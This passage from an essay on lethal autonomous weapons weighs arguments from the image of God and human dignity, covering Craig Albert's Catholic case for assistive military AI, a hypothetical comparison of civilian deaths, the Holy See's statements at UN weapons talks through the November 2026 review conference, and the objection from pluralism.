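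In a later article in Communications of the ACM, he suggested also using the technology as an ethical adviser to human soldiers. Neither side has given this idea enough attention. A governor that can only block attacks never decides to kill anyone. An army could put one on a weapon that a person fires, so that each attack needs both the person's decision and the program's clearance. None of the arguments from the image of God counts against this arrangement, as long as the person still judges each attack and doesn't leave that to the program.

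### A Catholic case for military AI

The strongest recent religious case for military AI is close to this cooperative arrangement. It comes from Craig Albert, a Catholic political scientist who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in Georgia. In July, Albert (2026) responded to *Magnifica Humanitas* in *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*. He agrees with number 198, where the pope forbids entrusting lethal decisions to machines, and says that armies should never use fully autonomous weapons.

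He defends AI that assists people. It could identify targets better, warn a crew that civilians have moved close to a target, estimate the damage from a strike, and make smaller and more accurate strikes possible. He disagrees with the pope's judgment that just war theory is outdated. He also disagrees with the encyclical's call for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" if it means that states should hold back from developing military AI.

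Albert's main reason is that other states and armed groups will develop the technology anyway. If democracies abstain, he argues, they give an advantage to those "who do not honor the imago Dei", and the vulnerable people the pope wants to protect will suffer. He uses the image of God to argue for acquiring military technology, whereas most religious writers in this debate use it to argue for restraint.

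Albert does not think people are in charge when an official approves strikes mechanically because time is short. He criticizes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. He also thinks the directive covers too little, because the person approving a strike would find it very hard to notice an error made early in the process of finding targets. He objects to a reported change in American targeting doctrine that would let AI initiate actions while humans monitor them, so he wants people to start attacks, not just supervise them. He wants Congress to pass a law requiring five guardrails, which are meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review and democratic oversight, and to cut off money for systems that break them. He also wants Congress to define "meaningful human control"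 but does not offer a definition himself.

It is difficult to accept the argument about adversaries only as far as Albert does. If an enemy's autonomous drones could react faster than any system that waits for a person, the vulnerable would be in danger again, and the same reasoning would favour building autonomous drones. Albert refuses because he thinks some lines should never be crossed. His position is reasonable, but it means he has principles other than protecting as many people as possible.

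### An invented example: 50 deaths or 30

In a hypothetical example, human crews kill 50 civilians in 1,000 strikes. Autonomous weapons kill 30 in the same number of strikes, against the same kinds of target and in the same conditions. All these civilians bear the image of God, so it may seem that anyone who takes the image seriously should choose the machines and save 20 lives.

That follows if the image is a value to protect in as many people as possible. Engelhardt and Kessler lean this way when they rank life above dignity. They add a religious reason, that someone who is killed loses the chance to answer God's call in this life. Another version of the argument doesn't depend on adding up lives. A woman who lives near a likely target doesn't know whether she will be among the dead, but the machines reduce her risk by two fifths, so she has her own reason to prefer them.

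On the other view, the image of God limits what people may do to one another, even for a good result. An army may not execute a captured family to frighten a city into surrender, even if a quick surrender might save hundreds. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* similarly says that in the just war tradition total welfare "is not the decisive moral consideration", and contrasts this with Arkin's test of whether fewer people die. The paper still defends killer robots on other grounds, so rejecting Arkin's test does not by itself lead to a ban.

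The comparison with the captured family also gives opponents of autonomous weapons limited support, because the army would kill that family as a means of saving others. The 30 civilian deaths are all accidents or side effects, as the 50 were, and none is a means of saving the other 20. A limit that rules out the machines therefore has to concern who makes the decision, which is the decider argument again. In this example, accepting that limit means 20 more civilians die.

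Pope Leo's description of human dignity as infinite does not remove the difficulty. If each life had infinite value in a mathematical sense, 50 deaths would be no worse than 30, and even a single crew choosing between those outcomes would have no reason to prefer 30. It makes more sense to read "infinite" as a refusal to trade one person for another. That refusal sets a limit, but it leaves open whether choosing the machines would be such a trade.

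The best reply for the defender of the limit is that the choice leaves out a third option, in which a human decides with the help of the same technology. Many of Arkin's advantages come from taking the soldier out of danger and giving him better information, and he could have both and still make the decision. A remotely piloted drone doesn't need to protect itself either, it can carry the same sensors, and a governor can block its pilot's mistakes. If crews with this equipment also killed about 30 civilians in 1,000 strikes, the case for autonomy would disappear without anyone having to weigh lives against the limit.

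In some cases, a person would still be too slow or the enemy would have jammed the radio link. Refusing to use the machine could then lead to deaths, and a defender of the limit has to accept those deaths or admit that the limit no longer holds when enough lives are at stake. Number 198 leaves little room for such exceptions. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, comes close to accepting the deaths. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still finds the moral objection strong enough to support a prohibition.

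### If the weapons make war easier

The comparison also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. The pope expects it to rise, because weapons that are easy to deploy make war more "feasible". In the invented example, the machines kill 3 civilians in every 100 strikes, so after 1,667 strikes they would have killed 50 and the saving would be gone.

The machines do more harm than the crews if the number of strikes grows by a factor greater than the ratio of the two death rates. Here the ratio is 5 to 3, so an increase of two thirds cancels the benefit. If the machines killed only 10 civilians in 1,000 strikes, they could make 5,000 strikes before reaching 50 deaths. A more accurate weapon therefore leaves more room for extra strikes, but it also gives a government more reason to order them.

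This calculation leaves out the soldiers. Suppose that every strike, by a crew or a machine, also kills one enemy soldier. The crews' 1,000 strikes then kill 1,050 people and the machines' 1,000 strikes kill 1,030. The machines would pass 1,050 deaths at about 1,020 strikes, an increase of only 2 per cent. Just war theory has reasons to count soldiers differently from civilians, because soldiers are taking part in the fighting. But someone who wants to protect as many bearers of the image as possible has to count soldiers too, because they bear it as fully as civilians do. The objection in favour of autonomous weapons then depends almost entirely on their not making strikes more frequent. More strikes might still save lives by ending a war sooner, but that claim would need its own evidence.

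There is very little evidence about how many civilians human crews or autonomous weapons kill per strike, and no public study compares the two under similar conditions. Arkin's survey covers soldiers' attitudes and admitted misconduct, and his governor ran only in simulation. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explained that convincing evidence was hard to gather because most such weapons did not yet exist. Ten years later, Albert still sees too little evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths, and he thinks the wars in Gaza and Iran lend weight to the pope's warning. Even a combat record could mislead. If armies used machines mostly in open desert and crews mostly in cities, the machines would look safer whatever their abilities.

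The claim that autonomous weapons would make war easier is also mostly a prediction. Horowitz observes that people had the same fear about artillery and manned aircraft, and that many now have it about drones. Arkin lists the claim among the objections to his proposal and says he has answered it elsewhere. According to Albert, the revised American doctrine is meant to "increase the tempo of operations", which shows that planners want to attack faster. This makes the assumption of a constant 1,000 strikes look doubtful, though it does not show that planners will attack more often or that politicians will start more wars.

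Because so little is known, whether to ban these weapons depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Engelhardt and Kessler call a ban premature until science has refuted Arkin's claim. But nobody has confirmed the claim either, and weapons are not normally presumed safe until proven unsafe. Arkin's own preference for a moratorium seems better, since it leaves the burden of proof with those who want to use the weapons.

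### Interceptors, tanks and people

A limit based on the image of God can lead to more deaths only where it applies, so it matters which weapons it covers. It does not cover a warship's guns when they fire at incoming missiles, because the missiles have nobody on board.

But air defences can also hit crewed aircraft. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft, and according to Horowitz nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction. An interceptor is outside the limit only while it is aimed at something unmanned. If it might fire on a crewed aircraft, a person should confirm the target.

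It is harder to tell whether the limit allows anti-tank weapons. Arkin counts anti-tank mines among the autonomous weapons that armies already have. Horowitz thinks autonomous attacks on ships and planes on a clear battlefield raise fewer problems than attacks in a city. Tanks seem similar, since civilians rarely drive them, and crew members who leave the tank are no longer the weapon's target. But the weapon is still likely to kill the people inside, so the limit applies even if it is called a weapon against equipment. The Catholic theologians' brief left open whether a commander who has judged the place and time of an attack must also judge each tank, and the answer determines whether the weapon is allowed.

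A target's surroundings also matter. Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar, will destroy the radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. A more capable version that could recognize the school might spare the children, but as Horowitz notes, the machine would then be making more of the decision. A veto helps here too, because software that only calls off an attack when it detects a school leaves the decision to attack with the person who launched the missile.

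The limit applies most clearly to anti-personnel drones. According to Good Faith Media, the makers of the Kargu-2 describe it as designed for "asymmetric warfare or antiterrorist operations". In that kind of fighting, combatants often wear no uniform and live among civilians. A drone choosing its own targets there would have to tell fighters from civilians, and a man surrendering from one reaching for a weapon. Arkin's program includes an instruction to treat wounded or surrendering enemies as noncombatants and to call friendly forces to take them prisoner, but he listed recognizing such people among the "profound technological challenges" still to be solved.

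A fixed gun is a possible exception. South Korea has one, with some automatic targeting features, aimed at the demilitarized zone along its border with North Korea. Horowitz finds it less troubling than a drone sent out to attack, because almost anyone it could aim at would be a lawful target. But a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect would have to walk through that zone. A gun that fired at anyone who crossed would kill him, whereas a guard could wait to find out what he wanted.

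## The Holy See at the United Nations weapons talks: a religious reason in secular law

Only states can make binding rules for armed drones and sentry guns. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is one of the treaty's 128 parties, so its diplomats take part in the talks as a delegation rather than as lobbyists.

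The Holy See has argued against autonomous weapons at the United Nations weapons talks since 2013, citing moral judgment, human dignity and human control. The image of God does not appear in its 2013 statement, in Pope Francis's speech to the G7 in 2024, or in the reasons Pope Leo XIV gave for his appeal to the Geneva talks in October 2026.

### From a statement on drones to a call for a ban

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi delivered the 2013 statement in Geneva on 14 November, a few months after Christof Heyns brought the subject to the Human Rights Council. Most of it concerns remotely piloted drones. Abi Ghanem, a colleague at the Holy See's mission, introduced the text in *Remarks on the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones* and wrote that it dealt exclusively with drones. Tomasi (2014) later described it the same way.

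In one paragraph on lethal autonomous weapons, Tomasi said the most critical concern was their "lack of ability" to "make moral judgments over life and death." He added that the weapons could not respect human rights or comply with the principle of humanity. He supported opening talks but did not ask for a ban.

Tomasi also applied the test of moral judgment to people, and a human in the loop did not satisfy him if that human could not make a sound decision. He said a person is "uniquely suited" to decide about life and death because a person can reason morally, while an automated system relies on its programming. But he doubted that drone operators had the training or time to reason well, and cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered burnout.

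The Holy See's demands grew over the following years. By April 2015, Tomasi thought it wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). His successor, Ivan Jurkovic, wanted a ban before such weapons became a reality. He warned that war would become "more detached from human agency" and call into question "the humanity of our societies" (Crux, *Vatican official prohibit killer robots now before they become reality*, 2018). By December 2021, the delegation was openly disappointed that the talks had produced so little (Zengarini, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, 2021).

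The Holy See's main reason changed less than its demands. In 2021, its delegation argued that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and that nobody can program it into a machine, Catholic News Agency reported. Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who added in March 2024 that machines, "being objects and not subjects", cannot truly think, feel, decide or answer for what they do. That August he said humans are capable of moral judgment because they are "endowed with reason", according to WFIN's *Holy See urges 'moratorium' on development of autonomous killing weapons*.

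A Catholic can recognize Thomas Aquinas in the phrase "endowed with reason", since Aquinas placed the image of God in the intellect, while a diplomat is more likely to think of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes all human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". Appealing to both makes the phrase useful in Geneva, but its focus on reason also makes the argument depend on what machines can do. Balestrero's claim that no set of algorithms could replicate moral judgment, "no matter how complex", is a prediction about technology as well as a statement about human beings.

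### Francis at the G7

Francis gave the argument its best-known form on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in southern Italy. *Pope Francis Attends the G7 Session on Artificial Intelligence* (Francis, 2024) records his distinction between a choice and a decision. He said a machine can make a "technical choice among several possibilities", using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision also requires a practical evaluation, which he connected with *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom that Aquinas's "prudence" translates. He said only human beings can decide in this sense.

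He concluded that people must keep a space for proper control over the choices AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it". He then asked the leaders to reconsider autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", and said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Under the distinction he drew, this rules out even a machine's technical choice that ends in someone's death.

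The dignity in this passage is mainly that of people who lose the power to decide. Francis feared a future in which people could no longer make decisions "about themselves and their lives". He did not say that a soldier killed by a drone suffers a special wrong, so the speech supports the decider argument much more clearly than the victim argument. Someone who quotes only the sentence about dignity could easily miss this.

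Francis quoted two passages of scripture to the heads of seven governments, one from Exodus on the skill that God's Spirit gives to craftsmen and the command in Genesis 2:15 to "till and keep" the earth. So he cannot have left out the image of God to avoid using the Bible in front of a secular audience. He may not have needed it, since his argument was about wise decisions and the image would have required its own explanation.

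### The appeals of 2026

The Holy See called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in August 2024. Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher, its foreign minister, made the same request at the UN Security Council, appealing to human dignity and the common good, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. The Holy See's delegation renewed the call in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating body in Geneva. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes the delegation's view that humanity had reached "a critical juncture" and contrasts it with an American policy of speeding up military AI.

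On 30 October Leo spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he made five points, two of which bear on weapons. One is that machines are tools and not persons, so giving them legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave victims confronting a faceless entity. The other is that people must never delegate certain decisions. Someone whose name goes onto a list of suspects, he said, risks becoming a mere piece of data.

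He then encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (English version quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). This October appeal went further than the passage on weapons in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he had asked for strict constraints and human control but not for a ban.

But his wording on control was looser. The English version requires "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", where the encyclical had required "control". The Italian word, *controllo*, can mean either. A supervisor who can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it is exercising oversight, so a government that wanted to keep supervised weapons would prefer the October wording. The Holy See's next document used "control" again.

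That document was a position paper for the CCW's review conference, dated 19 November. According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the Holy See repeats in it the encyclical's claim that moral judgment involves "conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people", and objects that AI has made war more impersonal by "reducing victims to data". Its case therefore concerns the person killed as well as the person who decides. Two of the paper's section titles mention human dignity, but the passages quoted in the Catholic press do not mention the image of God.

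The paper proposes that states suspend the development and use of these weapons while they negotiate a binding agreement. The agreement would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any others likely to kill or injure someone by accident, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that states would regulate the rest, and that the Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organization to supervise AI.

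This proposal covers most of what an argument from the image of God would cover, since it focuses on people and allows machines that shoot down rockets. But a drone that hunts crewed tanks may fall outside both halves of the prohibition. Its makers could say that it targets a vehicle, not human beings, even though the crew's deaths would hardly be accidental. A negotiator who shared the Holy See's reasons would want to close this gap.

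Some church bodies do explicitly mention the image of God. The Alabama Baptist State Convention did so in its resolution on AI that same month, but it was addressing Baptists, who already accept Genesis, unlike many of the governments the Holy See was addressing.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into Saturday the 21st. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Jurist cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in which 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

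The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Either country could block the proposal alone under the consensus rule.

The conference instead told its Group of Governmental Experts, which has held the talks so far, to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until it has been drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

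There is no sign that theology affected the result. The reported disputes were about procedure, whether existing law was adequate, and whether new rules should be binding. A government can believe that every soldier bears the image of God and still think the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers well enough.

Leo had anticipated part of the problem in October, when he said that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI but lack institutions to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reported this as his main message. If he is right, a better argument from Genesis would have made little difference to the weapons talks.

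### Should a law for everyone rest on a doctrine many reject?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind atheists, Buddhists and Hindus as well as Jews and Christians. The objection from pluralism is that nobody should have to obey a law whose only justification is a religious doctrine they do not share. The American philosopher John Rawls made the most influential version of this argument, which holds that basic laws need reasons that citizens of different beliefs could reasonably accept.

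In 1948, during the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Brazil proposed that Article 1 describe human beings as created in the image and likeness of God. Peng-chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that his country's large population had different traditions, and asked his colleagues to leave such metaphysical questions out. Brazil withdrew the proposal. The article affirms that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights", without saying where their dignity comes from.

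The Holy See already answers the objection through its usual practice in Geneva. It speaks of dignity, which states have accepted in the Declaration and later treaties, without asking them to accept the doctrine that Catholics believe underlies dignity. The objection therefore applies more to writers such as Robert Maginnis, who wanted the image of God stated openly as the foundation. Even he could offer it to Christians as their own reason without asking for a treaty to include it.

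Restating the image of God as dignity has a drawback, because "dignity" is vague. Francis used the word mainly for people's power to decide, while the November paper also applies it to victims whom AI reduces to data. Delegates can agree that autonomous weapons offend human dignity without noticing that they disagree about whose dignity it is. The disagreement would matter when they had to decide whether a commander's general approval is enough, or whether each person attacked has a claim to somebody's attention.

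Another reply is that people can support the same rule for different reasons. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, reported that its experts agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Francis similarly told the G7 that even if the world cannot find a single set of values, it can find "shared principles" for settling conflicts. His example was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 document that he hoped religions, international organizations and large companies could support.

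There is good evidence that this kind of agreement is possible. In August 2026 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, issued a joint appeal for a binding treaty. In the passages Silverman quotes, they warn that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They don't rely on religious doctrine in those passages, but they set the same limit as the Holy See. Human Rights Watch, also a secular organization, has cited both popes in its campaign for a treaty.

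The agreement could weaken if machines come to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because some of the Holy See's allies would then drop their objections while the Holy See would not. An alliance is still reasonable, since many treaties depend on parties with different motives. But the text would have to prohibit machines from targeting people at all, because a ban on inaccurate weapons would satisfy only one side of the alliance.

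Believers sometimes reply that secular dignity is a religious idea restated in secular terms. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who was not religious, supported this view when he described the equal dignity of all people as a translation of the biblical teaching that they are made in God's image. If so, it is odd to treat the doctrine as foreign to secular law.

This counts against the view that religious ideas have nothing to offer public debate. It is weaker evidence that dignity still needs the doctrine, since people can keep an idea after giving up the beliefs that produced it. Dignity also has other sources. Cicero wrote about the dignity of human nature before Christianity existed, and Kant based dignity on the capacity to act by moral law.

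### What the image adds to dignity

If "dignity" is a sufficient reason for a treaty to bar machines from deciding to kill, the argument may not need the image of God.

The belief that humans are made in God's image adds very little to the rules themselves. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, prohibiting those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and regulating the rest. The Holy See's proposal has almost the same structure, and a negotiator would struggle to tell from the texts alone which one came from a religious body.

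The image of God can add a reason for the rule. Guterres and Spoljaric call the targeting of humans by machines a *moral* red line, but the practical concerns Silverman quotes beside it are harm to civilians and laws that have fallen behind technology. Those concerns give no reason to reject an accurate weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers. A secular writer who objects to such a weapon needs an account of what soldiers are owed, and many such accounts rest on a capacity. Leonard Kahn's rests chiefly on the ability to govern one's own life, which newborns do not have. A secular writer can also affirm, as the Declaration does, that everyone simply has dignity. Those who accept the relational reading of the image can say why: God gives each person this worth before that person can do anything.

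The image of God also gives believers a reason, independent of public opinion, to oppose autonomous weapons. In August 2024 the Holy See pointed to a growing "conscience publique" about these weapons. The phrase recalls the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war since 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. The clause is one of the few ways a moral objection can enter the law directly. But the public may grow used to autonomous weapons, as it grew used to artillery, and the appeal to conscience would lose force. The doctrine of the image would not change, though the Church's interpretation of it might, since Leo concedes that the Church took eighteen centuries to see clearly what the image meant for slavery.

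Habermas also argued that translation could lose part of the original meaning, as it did when people turned sin into guilt under human law. The reckoning that God demands in Genesis 9:5 is a good example of what can be lost. Suppose a government classifies the records of an attack, so that no court can find out who released the drone or why. The officer who released it may never have to explain himself under a treaty, but if the man he killed bore God's image, the officer still owes God an account of that death. No treaty can enforce that obligation, and an officer who does not believe in God has no reason to fear it.
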